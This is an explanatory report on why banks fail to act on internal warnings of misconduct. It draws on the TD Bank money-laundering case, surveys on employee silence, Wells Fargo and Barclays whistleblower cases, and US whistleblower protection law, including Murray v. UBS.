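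Branch staff could see what was going on. In August 2020 one branch manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." A third branch manager begged his regional managers to act because his tellers no longer felt comfortable. In February 2021 an employee asked how Sze's purchases could not be money laundering, and a colleague in the back office replied, "oh it 100% is."

Employees at the bank who saw something suspicious were supposed to file an "unusual transaction referral" with the anti-money-laundering department. They often failed to, but they did file some referrals, which they wrote in plain language. In January 2020 an employee wrote that a customer might belong to a group that was laundering money.

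The team that received these referrals had too few people and a slow manual process, so backlogs built up. To reduce the number of referrals, a senior manager approved a procedure in August 2020 that let the team tell branches to stop filing them on customers it already knew about, unless the customers' behaviour changed or went on for more than 60 days. This broke the bank's own policy. Several branch employees who received the instruction concluded that the bank was comfortable with Sze's activity.

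The US bank had a second chance to catch Sze. Throughout 2020, the executive responsible for its compliance with money-laundering law received regular reports on unusual cash activity. The February report highlighted two companies in Sze's network that had bought $8.5 million of official bank checks, almost entirely with cash. She did not read the reports carefully because she assumed that other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. The bank eventually filed suspicious activity reports with the government about the network, but they left out Sze and covered only about 70% of the suspicious activity.

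In another scheme, criminals were paying money into TD accounts in the United States and withdrawing it from cash machines in Colombia. In April 2019 a new intelligence team in the compliance department linked 74 such accounts, identified the branches where the activity was most common and recommended looking for "inside jobs". By September the most senior anti-money-laundering executives had seen versions of the analysis.

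They made none of the recommended changes in the next eighteen months. Compliance staff discussed tighter account rules with the retail business, but the bank dropped the idea because it would affect the "customer experience" and require extra staff. Withdrawals in Colombia rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. The analysts had also been right about insiders. Five branch employees were helping launderers, often for bribes, and the bank identified none of them until police arrested the first in October 2023.

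Compliance employees had meanwhile spent years asking for better automatic monitoring. From 2018 to early 2024 the system did not monitor 92% of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion. Staff proposed covering domestic electronic transfers after a risk assessment in 2012, but an executive refused. Others raised the gap again in 2019 and 2020 without success. When the bank did add payments made through Zelle, a money-transfer app, it used rules designed for wire transfers. These flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but the bank capped each customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 in thirty days, so the rules could hardly ever flag anyone. Staff pointed this out, but in late 2021 the department shelved the project to fix it on the grounds that the problem was not "an exposed risk or regulatory need".

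Many of these refusals stemmed from what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was supposed to grow. The bank spent less on US money-laundering compliance in 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose by about 26%. The two top compliance executives cited staying within flat budgets as an achievement in their own performance reviews.

This also discouraged them from asking for more. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes a 2016 presentation in which the head of the investigations unit reported being more than a dozen employees short but recommended waiting before hiring any. (TD has neither admitted nor denied the parts of this order that go beyond its guilty plea.) A shortage like that can go unreported to a board because the manager who should escalate it expects to be refused.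 But the boards did receive internal audit's findings about the monitoring system, and the board of the US parent company knew that inadequate staffing was a root cause of persistent problems.

Outsiders finally forced TD Bank to change. Police and prosecutors alerted the bank to one money-laundering network in April 2022. By then, branch staff had filed two referrals about the network, and it had moved nearly $120 million. The U.S. Department of Justice put the combined penalties in its case at $1.8 billion, and FinCEN ordered an independent review to identify employees who had been involved or had failed to escalate what they knew.

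The plea agreement also requires a confidential reporting system with protection against reprisals. But TD's branch staff had mainly lacked a department with the time and authority to use what they sent in. The agreement addresses this by committing the bank to give investigations sufficient resources and to review internal referrals. The promise of regular reports on unusual transactions is less reassuring, because the bank was already producing such reports and nobody read them.

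### The three banks by stage, and the banks that are missing

| Stage | Commonwealth Bank's planners | HBOS, by Moore's account | TD Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Compliance team and colleagues | Moore, as head of regulatory risk | Branch and compliance staff |
| Reporting | Compliance already knew; whistleblowers went first to the regulator | Directly to the board | Internal referrals, but too few |
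| Recognising a pattern | Known, but complaints allegedly handled singly | Yes | Yes for Colombian withdrawals; largely missed for Sze |
| Passing upward | Reached managers, barely reached the bank's board | Reached the board | Reached top compliance executives; boards saw some audit findings |
| Acting | Managers promoted the adviser | Chief executive dismissed Moore | Executives rejected or shelved repairs |
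| What exposed it | Trade press, whistleblowers and a slow regulator | The bank's collapse and Moore's evidence to Parliament | Law enforcement |

Like Wells Fargo, Commonwealth Bank and TD had staff who saw the trouble and executives who faced an expensive remedy. Fixing the problem meant compensating clients at Commonwealth Bank, and a bigger budget and some inconvenience to customers at TD. The failures otherwise differ a good deal. TD's referral team discouraged reports because it could not cope with them, while Commonwealth Bank's auditors had no trouble getting theirs to a board committee.

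But these cases cannot show how often internal channels fail. Suppose a hundred banks each receive a serious warning, and ninety act on it and avoid both scandal and inquiry. All the case studies then come from the other ten, where investigators find warnings that nobody acted on. A reader of those ten inquiries would conclude that channels never work, although in this invented example they work nine times out of ten. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important email much easier to pick out than it was on the day it arrived.

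Surveys avoid part of this problem because they don't start from scandals. *Stopping Corporate Wrongs* cites a 2006 KPMG survey of large Australian and New Zealand organisations in which employees or related parties reported 43% of wrongdoing, while internal controls identified 38% and audits 7%. KPMG's next survey, in 2008, found internal controls more effective. The figures are old and cover all kinds of organisations, and discovering wrongdoing is not the same as stopping it. Still, they count against the idea that internal reports are usually useless.

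The case of Anthony Awkar, another Commonwealth Bank planner, is a partial counterexample, though it does not clearly show that an employee's report stopped retail misconduct before it spread. The bank reported him to the police for forgery, and ASIC later banned him, partly on that evidence. But ASIC did not say in its account to the senators whether a colleague's report started the bank's investigation, and the bank still had to compensate some of his clients.

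TD's rivals are a closer comparison because they faced the same scheme at about the same time and changed their rules. In September 2019, TD's compliance managers acknowledged among themselves that criminals withdrawing cash in Colombia were coming to TD because other banks had already shut them out. A teller's report or a monitoring system may have led those banks to make the changes, but because they acted, no prosecutor has had a reason to find out what prompted them.

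## Silence: why people who know of misconduct do not report it

At Wells Fargo and TD Bank, some employees reported the misconduct they saw, but many others who knew about it did not. Researchers use the term "silence" for deliberately withholding a concern. This includes staff who complain only to one another, but not a teller who hasn't noticed that a colleague forges signatures or one who has noticed but thinks it harmless, because neither has a concern to withhold.

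The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more willing to stay and try. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality often leave first, and that the organisation then loses the complaints that could have led it to fix its problems. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) points out that later research based on his model found that dissatisfied employees often do not choose voice. One interviewee in the study, at an internet consulting firm, said that everybody had known about a problem there, that people hadn't spoken up and that many of them had quit.

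### How common silence is

Surveys suggest that between a third and three fifths of people who witness misconduct at work do not report it. In a survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries, 64% of those aware of misconduct had raised it, according to *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024), from the Institute of Business Ethics (IBE), a British charity. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research body, found the same rate in the United States for 2023 (ECI, 2025). Ethisphere's *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies, puts the reporting rate at about half. Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior* gives 40%, based on an analysis by the polling company Gallup.

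There is no clear trend either. The international rate rose from 57% in 2021, according to IBE (2024), while ECI's American rate fell from 75% in 2017.

People overestimate how likely they are to report misconduct. In a 2020 Gallup survey, nine in ten employees said they would report unethical behaviour if they saw it. Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* gives a similar figure of more than 85%, but less than half of those who witnessed misconduct reported it. The two groups are not perfectly comparable, since people who have witnessed misconduct are more likely to work in places where reporting it is dangerous. Even so, a company that asks its staff whether they would speak up should expect their answers to overstate how many will.

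### Fear and futility

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time business degrees. Thirty-four had at some point kept an important concern from their bosses. The researchers sorted the reasons for this silence into categories, and most people gave more than one.

| What interviewees expected if they spoke up | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| A label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
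| Damage to a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| No result | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm or embarrassment to somebody else | 20% |

More of them worried about their standing with colleagues than about punishment. Milliken and colleagues suggest that the two are connected. Once people think of someone as a troublemaker, they trust her less, tell her less and help her less. Her work suffers, and eventually her prospects do too. This can happen without a manager punishing her, so a rule against retaliation would not prevent it.

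The sample was small, and most of the concerns had little to do with fraud. The most common was poor performance by a colleague or boss, and only 20% of the interviewees mentioned a question of ethics or fairness. Fear for one's job is more prominent in surveys specifically about misconduct. Among the witnesses in IBE's 2024 survey who kept quiet, 34% said reporting might have put their jobs at risk. ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024), based on more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries, found that 62% saw at least one risk of personal harm in reporting, and 24% did not trust the company to keep their report confidential.

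Some of this fear may be exaggerated, because frightened people more easily remember whatever confirms their fear. But employees decide whether to report based on the reprisals they expect, however often reprisals actually happen. ECI found that 82% of witnesses reported misconduct in workplaces with a strong "speak-up culture", compared with 61% in those with a weak one. This difference is less informative than it sounds, because ECI measures the strength of the culture partly by whether employees fear retaliation.

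Senior people also stay silent about misconduct. According to EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members had chosen not to report a concern about misconduct in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. Directors probably hear about more misconduct, which would explain part of the gap.

In IBE's survey, fear for one's job and the belief that nothing would change were equally common, at 34% each, the same as in 2021. The two call for different remedies. Anonymity and legal protection make reporting less risky, but they don't help someone who expects the company to ignore the report, who needs to see that earlier reports had results.

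Employees also learn from one another what to expect if they speak up. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that staff develop a shared belief that speaking up is unwise, which keeps people silent across the organisation. Their paper did not test this theory, but the later interviews offer some support. A woman at a financial firm knew that a colleague had complained to their boss and that the boss had replied, "you got what you deserved". She concluded that complaining would get her nowhere and only make her look bad, so she kept quiet.

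Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* summarises a study by James Detert and Linda Treviño, who conducted 89 interviews in four units of a large technology company. They found that leaders two to five levels above an employee, as well as her immediate boss, affected whether she spoke up. A branch manager who welcomes bad news may therefore achieve little if her staff fear the regional president.

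### Unspoken rules

People often stay silent without being consciously afraid. For *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) interviewed staff at a large corporation and found that they held back even suggestions that would have helped the company, because of beliefs about speaking up that they took for granted. They then ran a survey to test how widely people held such beliefs. In two further studies, they developed questionnaires to measure five of these beliefs, and the answers helped predict who stayed silent, even after accounting for other known causes.

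The blog post *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists five beliefs that discourage employees from speaking up. Employees assume that the boss identifies with current practices and will take criticism of them personally. They think that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, and that they should not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss. They also believe that speaking up is bad for their careers. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the researchers as saying that people often experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear.

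A Wells Fargo teller who followed these rules could have reported very little. She usually could not prove that a customer had never agreed to an account, and the sales goals came from far above her boss, so questioning them meant bypassing several managers. A promise of protection might not have persuaded her to report, because she would still have felt that it was not her place to raise the matter.

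### Assuming that somebody else has reported it

People may also keep quiet because the problem is so well known. In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) compared them with bystanders in an emergency, who each feel less responsible when others are watching. They surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company and found that employees were less willing to raise a problem if they thought their colleagues also knew about it. The survey could not show whether this belief caused their reluctance, so the researchers also ran experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults, and found the same result.

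According to Maryland Smith (2019), the business school where some of the researchers worked, the effect remained after they controlled for whether employees felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference, so it is a separate cause of silence. The researchers expected it to be strongest where colleagues get on well with the manager, since each employee can then assume that someone else will mention the problem. Maryland Smith's *Rumors, Open Secrets and Tesla's Blind Spot* adds that online rumours may similarly hinder reform, because an employee who sees a problem discussed everywhere feels less obliged to take it to management.

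Sometimes the assumption is wrong, as it was for the TD Bank executive who left her cash reports to colleagues who never received them. At Wells Fargo it was partly right, since senior managers did know about the cheating. If staff realise that their managers know, and then nothing happens, they may infer that the managers approve.

### Taking part and getting used to it

Someone who has joined in the misconduct has more to lose by reporting it. Wells Fargo dismissed most of the people it caught, so a banker who reported a colleague's fake accounts risked drawing investigators' attention to his own. The sales goals also reduced the number of witnesses who had not cheated themselves. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo regulator punishes leaders who created culture of fear* quotes the OCC's allegation that the bank was better at detecting staff who missed their goals than staff who cheated. A banker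 who had fallen behind could reasonably conclude that cheating was safer, and once he had cheated, he too had a reason to stay silent.

There is little direct evidence on how many employees stay silent because they took part in the misconduct. IBE (2021) offered respondents ten specific reasons for not speaking up, but having taken part was not one of them. Of the employees who had been aware of misconduct, 37% had felt pressure to compromise their organisation's standards, compared with 5% of other employees, which suggests that many witnesses have also been pushed to join in. Yet employees who had felt such pressure were more likely to raise concerns about misconduct (68%, against 51% of those who had not). Those who spoke up may have been mainly the ones who resisted the pressure, but the survey did not separate them from those who gave in.

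Over time, people can also come to see misconduct as normal. A new banker whose colleagues all tell customers that a debit card comes automatically with an account may never learn that customers are supposed to choose whether to have one. A more experienced banker may object at first, but after hearing that every branch does it, he may come to accept the practice and no longer have a concern to report.

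In IBE's 2021 survey, half of those who had been aware of misconduct agreed that minor breaches of the rules are inevitable in a modern organisation, compared with 38% of the other respondents. Exposure to misconduct may have made them more tolerant, or rule-breaking may be more common where people already tolerate it. Surveys like this also miss people who have fully accepted the misconduct around them. IBE asked about conduct that respondents thought had violated the law or their organisation's standards, and these people would answer that they had seen none. They won't call a hotline either, so the company has to find the problem in its own data or through a newcomer.

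### The arithmetic of many witnesses

With so many reasons to keep quiet, it may seem natural that a large scandal should stay hidden. Simple arithmetic suggests otherwise. The calculation for repeated warnings also works for witnesses. If n people know about some misconduct and each reports it with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore

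1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 500 witnesses each independently have a 1% chance of reporting misconduct, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. With five witnesses at 10% each, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Each of the five is ten times as likely to report, but the misconduct will probably stay hidden. The difference is greater if a single report is too easy to explain away. The chance of at least three reports is about 88% for the 500 witnesses and less than 1% for the five.

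Silence alone cannot explain why a company fails to learn of misconduct that thousands of its employees have seen, because some will report it even if nearly all of them keep quiet. Silence can fully explain the failure when only a few people know, as with a fraud inside a finance department.

Even then, the witnesses have to be much more reluctant to report than the people in the surveys. At Gallup's rate of 40%, at least one of five witnesses would report 92% of the time. But the surveys cover all kinds of misconduct, much of it fairly ordinary, and IBE's survey counts a concern as raised if the employee mentioned it to a manager. People who discover that their own boss is committing a crime are probably far less likely to report it.

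The formula also assumes that witnesses decide independently, but they rarely do, because people who work for the same manager have the same reasons to be afraid. If the staff in half of all workplaces are too frightened to report anything, and those in the other half report at twice the average rate, the chance of at least one report falls from 41% to 34% for five witnesses, and from 99% to 50% for 500. Shared fear can thus remove much of the advantage of having more witnesses. However, 500 people spread across a branch network have many different managers, so they are less likely than five people in the same office to all be too frightened to report.

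The bystander effect also violates the assumption, because each witness becomes less willing to report as the number of witnesses grows. If willingness were inversely proportional to the number of witnesses, extra witnesses would not raise the chance of a report. Five people who each have a 10% chance of reporting produce at least one report about 40% of the time, and so do 500 people who each have a 0.1% chance. Exit has a similar effect if the employees most troubled by the misconduct resign, because those who remain are less likely to report it.

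Colleagues can also encourage one another to report. In a study that followed employees in their daily work and in an experiment, *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* found that seeing a colleague speak up inspired others to do so. Reports may therefore come in clusters, with a long silence before the first and several more soon after. The company's response to the first report is especially important because the colleagues who might follow are watching.

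### The 700 complaints at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's hotline received many complaints of misconduct. In December 2009, an OCC examiner read the bank's EthicsLine report for the first three quarters of that year, which listed 521 complaints of sales-integrity violations. The next quarterly report listed 667, according to *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2020), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general.

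On 13 January 2010, examiners asked Tolstedt about the 700 whistleblower complaints concerning the gaming of incentive plans. The figure appears to be a rounded total for 2009. According to the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), she said the number was high mainly because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated and dealt with. She added that the bank kept incentive pay in the branches to 10% to 20% of total cash pay to limit how strongly it motivated staff.

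A culture of openness explains why staff reported cheating, since a busy hotline can be a sign that employees trust it, but it does not explain why there was so much cheating. If the complaints were valid, as Tolstedt said, the bank had hundreds of cases of cheating. The limit on incentive pay was irrelevant to the many bankers who cheated because they feared losing their jobs.

The examiners later told the inspector general that they had confidence in the bank's explanation for the rise in complaints because the bank had a solid reputation. The OCC's own review found no evidence that the examiners had required the bank to analyse the risks or had looked for the root cause themselves.

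Still, most Wells Fargo employees who knew of misconduct probably never reported it. The 700 hotline complaints amount to one for every eight or nine branches. If 70,000 employees had known of some cheating that year and each had a 1% chance of calling the hotline, it would have received the same number. The 70,000 is invented, but the OCC alleged that far more employees than that took part over the years. The hotline's figures understate how many spoke up, because some staff told a manager or human resources instead. Very few went to the regulator. Between March 2012 and September 2016, the OCC's large-bank supervisors received 14 whistleblower cases about the bank's sales practices.

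More reporting would have made the evidence stronger and might have exposed branches that produced no complaints. But it is hard to believe that another 700 complaints would have made the difference. By January 2010 the head of the business and her regulator had already discussed the first 700 face to face, and those had been treated as proof of a healthy culture.

Silence may have mattered more among senior people. Thousands of employees knew about particular fake accounts, but only a few executives and control staff knew how many people the bank dismissed for them each year. Those few also answered to the executives who had set the sales goals, and a group that small can stay silent without coordinating.

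## Retaliation: how reprisal works and what protects a person who reports

Retaliation means harming a person at work because they raised a concern. Dismissal is the most visible form, but a manager can also retaliate slowly, by giving the employee a poor review or duller assignments, or by no longer inviting them to meetings. US law covers some of this slower treatment. The Employment Law Group, a law firm, explains that the main statute for consumer finance forbids demotion, threats, harassment and any conduct that would dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting. The employee still has to show that raising the concern was a reason for the treatment.

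### Reprisal and ordinary discipline

Like other employees, people who report misconduct sometimes miss targets, break rules or lose their jobs in reorganisations. Suppose a bank dismisses 4% of its staff every year, and 1,000 employees make reports. Even without retaliation, about 40 of them would lose their jobs within a year. If the bank dismisses 60, retaliation probably explains about 20 of the dismissals, but nobody can tell from the total which 20. An investigator who reviews the 60 files one at a time may find a plausible reason for dismissal in every one.

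Wells Fargo's sales goals made it easy for a manager to find a reason to get rid of a banker who complained, because many bankers must have had a missed target on record. The manager could enforce a standard against that banker while overlooking it for others.

The best evidence of retaliation is therefore often a comparison with colleagues who did not report. In 2019 Wells Fargo dismissed a senior manager in its commercial bank, near Chicago, who had repeatedly reported suspected wire fraud and other violations to area managers and the ethics line. The bank gave no reason at first and later cited a restructuring. Investigators found that it had treated other managers removed in that restructuring differently, according to the September 2022 announcement *US Department of Labor orders Wells Fargo to pay more than $22M*. Wells Fargo told Fox 32 Chicago that the findings did not rest on an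 evidentiary hearing and that it would appeal (*Wells Fargo ordered to pay $22 million to fired manager*).

Colleagues rarely have the information to make such a comparison. They know that someone complained and is now gone, but the employer usually keeps personnel matters confidential, so it cannot explain even a justified dismissal. In the invented example, all 60 dismissals could look like reprisals to colleagues. A company can therefore make its staff afraid to report even if it has never retaliated against anyone.

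### The evidence on Wells Fargo

In April 2017, two conflicting accounts of how Wells Fargo treated people who reported misconduct appeared a week apart. The first came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal statutes. It concerned a manager in the Los Angeles area who had told his superiors and the bank's ethics hotline that he suspected two bankers under him of fraud (OSHA, 2017). The bank, which had previously rated his work well, gave him 90 days to find another position there and dismissed him in 2010 when he could not. He had not found work in banking since. OSHA ordered the bank to reinstate him and pay about $5.4 million.

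Wells Fargo's directors published their investigation the following week. They said in a footnote that their lawyers, Shearman & Sterling, had not identified a pattern of retaliation against retail staff who complained about sales pressure or practices, but that the review was limited and still under way.

The lawyers started from a list of 115 possible whistleblower cases of all kinds, which the bank's own human resources lawyers had compiled. They picked ten that might concern sales misconduct and found no documents suggesting "purposeful retaliation". They also asked to interview eleven former employees, but only three agreed. Reports to the board's audit committee described nine cases of possible retaliation over sales practices, and the lawyers had not finished reviewing seven of them when the directors published their report.

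The bank's outside employment lawyers did much more of the work, reading files on 885 employees. These employees had either given their names to EthicsLine since 2011 and faced disciplinary action within a year of calling, or told the press in the month after the 2016 settlements that the bank had retaliated against them. The lawyers thought eight of the files raised "concerns". Shearman & Sterling was still checking those eight and ten others.

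Eight out of 885 is less than 1%, but this offers limited reassurance because lawyers working for the bank made that judgment from files that managers had largely written. The 885 does not prove that retaliation was common either. The callers could have raised any subject, and the footnote gives neither the total number who identified themselves nor the rate at which the bank disciplined similar employees who never called. Comparing the discipline rate for callers who identified themselves with the rate for similar employees who never called could have revealed a pattern that no single file would show, but none of the steps in the review did this.

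In July, OSHA (2017) issued a second order, for a branch manager in Pomona, California. She had reported at least three private bankers under her for opening accounts and enrolling customers in products without their knowledge or consent, and the bank had dismissed her in September 2011. OSHA awarded her $577,500 and reinstatement. OSHA does not name complainants, but the press identified her as Claudia Ponce de Leon.

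These orders are evidence that the bank punished particular people for reporting, but weaker evidence than a court verdict. OSHA investigates and hears from both sides, then decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe the complaint. Wells Fargo told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that the Pomona order was preliminary and that there had been no hearing on the merits. American Banker's *Wells Fargo fighting order to rehire whistleblower* reports that the bank promised new evidence on appeal. ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo, Ending Appeal, Settles Whistleblower's Retaliation Case* (2018) reports that the two sides settled in January 2018, so no judge ruled on that evidence.

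The directors' finding and the orders can both be right. OSHA asked whether a report had contributed to a dismissal, whereas Shearman & Sterling looked for documents suggesting deliberate reprisal, which few managers would put in writing. Two cases and ten files are also too few to settle whether there was a pattern. What dismissed employees told reporters is weaker evidence of why the bank dismissed them, since some had their own misconduct to explain, but it is better evidence of what other staff were likely to hear and believe.

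Both managers in the OSHA orders had reported people below them, which ought to be the safest kind of report. Reporting may have been dangerous for them because the suspect sales also counted towards their own bosses' results. Tellers and junior bankers were probably more exposed to retaliation, but they are less likely to appear in orders like these because compensation depends largely on lost pay, which makes a teller's claim worth less to a lawyer.

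### Anonymity and the Barclays letters

Anonymity can prevent retaliation because a manager who doesn't know who complained has nobody to punish. It works badly if only two or three people could have known the facts in the report. It also depends on the company not trying to find out who wrote it.

In June 2016, a director of the British bank Barclays received a letter signed "John Q. Public" from someone claiming to be a shareholder. It raised concerns about a senior recruit and about how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with personal issues concerning the recruit at a previous employer. A second letter, purportedly from a group of Barclays employees, made similar allegations. The *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of Britain's two main bank regulators, describes what Staley did next.

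He asked the bank's security department to find the author of the first letter. The next day, the heads of compliance, legal and human resources advised him not to, and he agreed to stop. On 8 July, compliance told him by telephone that the allegations about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated. Three days later he told the security department that he had clearance to resume the search. By the end of the month, contacts in the United States had supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage. The security department then tried and failed to get video footage of the purchase, and nobody identified the author.

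Staley said he had understood from the call that the bank no longer regarded the letter as a whistleblower's. The PRA accepted that he had made a mistake, although it also reported that compliance had told him on the call that it would not try to identify the author. New York's financial regulator took a harsher view. According to KYC360's *New Lessons from the Barclays Whistleblowing Case*, the regulator found that the head of the whistleblowing team had reminded Staley on 9 July not to pursue the writers.

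The PRA and the FCA, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, fined Staley a combined £642,430 in May 2018, while he was still chief executive. Each set its fine at 10% of his relevant annual income, less a discount for settling early. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he had lacked integrity. Barclays had to report to both regulators every year until the end of 2020 on how it handled whistleblowing, including any attempt to identify an anonymous reporter. New York fined the bank $15 million in December 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018). New York did not fine Staley, but the bank had cut his 2016 bonus, according to American Banker.

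Barclays had a policy of protecting anonymous reporters, with an exception for allegations that its whistleblowing team found to be both false and malicious. Staley believed from the start that the letters were malicious, as people accused of something often do. The exception was therefore safe only if someone other than the accused decided when it applied. But the security department took his word that he had clearance, and the board did not learn of the search until early 2017. A rule requiring security staff to confirm such a request with compliance would probably have stopped the search.

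Reporting anonymously can also make a retaliation case harder to win. The employee has to show that her report helped cause her dismissal, which is difficult if nobody officially knew she had made it, because even a manager who guessed correctly can deny knowing.

### Which reports US law protects

Several federal laws protect US bank employees who report misconduct, and they differ over who has to receive the report.

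| Law | Subject of the report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Suspected fraud or securities violations involving a publicly traded company | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress |
| Consumer Financial Protection Act (2010) | Suspected violations of consumer finance law | The employer or a government authority |
| Statute for bank employees (1989) | Possible violations of any law, gross mismanagement or a specific public danger | A federal banking agency or the Attorney General |
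| Securities provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Violations of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

The second of these laws, the *Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010*, is the most useful to a banker who discovers fake accounts. It protects employees who tell their employer about a suspected violation, even as part of their ordinary duties, and those who refuse to take part in one. Employers generally cannot make staff give up these rights or force them to take such disputes to private arbitration. The protection took effect in July 2011, two months before Wells Fargo dismissed Ponce de Leon. OSHA found that the bank had violated both this act and Sarbanes-Oxley.

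The older statute, the U.S. Code's *Depository institution employee protection remedy*, protects reports on a wider range of subjects, but only if they are made to the authorities. It also excludes anyone who deliberately took part in the violation, though such people often know best how the misconduct works. A Wells Fargo banker who had opened fake accounts to keep her job and then confessed to the OCC could not have relied on it.

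These laws protect warnings about risk less reliably than reports of violations. Sarbanes-Oxley and the 2010 consumer act both require the employee to reasonably believe that someone is breaking the law. The employee who wrote to Wells Fargo's executives that a sales target would force staff to cheat predicted violations but identified none, so it is uncertain whether a court would have protected that employee.

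The SEC provisions do not protect someone who reports only internally. This was unclear until *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation did not apply to Paul Somers. He alleged that his employer had dismissed him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. The act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, and Somers had not done so.

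As the National Law Review explains, employees who report only internally therefore lose Dodd-Frank's double back pay, six-year time limit and direct access to a court. The law firm Akin Gump notes in *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* that they can still use Sarbanes-Oxley if they complain to the Labor Department in time. The Supreme Court's ruling matters less to branch staff than to people who work with securities, because the consumer finance law still covers reports to an employer. In March 2025, U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025*, which would extend the Dodd-Frank protection to people who report to a superior.

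### Proving that a report contributed to a dismissal

Sarbanes-Oxley and the consumer finance law deal with mixed motives in two steps. First, the employee must show that her report was probably a "contributing factor" in what the employer did to her, though it need not have been the main reason. If she succeeds, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report.

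This rule helps an employee whose record is not perfect. Suppose a banker missed her sales target, reported forged signatures and then lost her job. She has to show that the report played a part in her dismissal, but not that the missed target was irrelevant. The bank then has to show that it would have dismissed her for the missed target alone. Records of colleagues who missed the same target and kept their jobs would be strong evidence against the bank.

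Trevor Murray researched mortgage-backed securities at the Swiss bank UBS and had to certify that his published views were his own. In December 2011 and again in January 2012, he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant his reports in favour of their business. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him, despite a recent strong review. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint. Murray sued, a jury found for him, and he won $903,300.

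The Second Circuit appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury did not have to find that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. An employer that treats someone worse because of a protected report breaks the law even if it bears no grudge. This matters because managers who push out a colleague for being "difficult" may feel no hostility and may sincerely think they are protecting the team.

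Murray still lost his verdict because the trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit held by two votes to one that this was too broad, because the report must actually cause or help cause the dismissal. The judges gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer before dismissing a whistleblower. Her report has affected how the company dismisses her, but it may have played no part in the decision to do so.

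According to Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), eight other federal appeals courts use the broader definition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again on 24 November 2025, as ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025) reports. Employees in the Second Circuit, which includes New York and its banks, may therefore find it harder to win. Murray still had no award nearly fourteen years after his dismissal, despite his earlier victory at the Supreme Court.

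Delay weakens the other protections too. The consumer finance law gives an employee 180 days to complain and the Labor Department 60 days to investigate, but OSHA ruled on Ponce de Leon's dismissal almost six years after it happened. Employers are supposed to obey reinstatement orders even while they appeal, but Wells Fargo told American Banker that it had not yet taken back the Los Angeles manager. By the time OSHA issued its order, he had been out of banking for about seven years, and anyone at his old branch considering a call to the hotline had seen only that he lost his job.

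### Whether protection leads to more reports

The effect of these laws on reporting is hard to measure. Congress changes the law for the whole country at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and companies seldom publish how many internal reports they receive. At Wells Fargo, complaints to EthicsLine kept rising after the consumer finance law took effect in 2011, but they had already been rising for years, so the increase is weak evidence of the law's effect.

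Surveys allow a rough estimate of how much protection could achieve. In the Institute of Business Ethics' 2024 survey, 36% of employees who were aware of misconduct had not raised it, and 34% of those said that reporting might have put their jobs at risk. Together, they make up

0.36 × 0.34 ≈ 0.12

or 12% of all witnesses. If perfect protection persuaded every one of them to report, the reporting rate would rise from 64% to 76%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of these people may also have expected the company to do nothing. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out people who feared something short of losing their jobs, such as a bad review.

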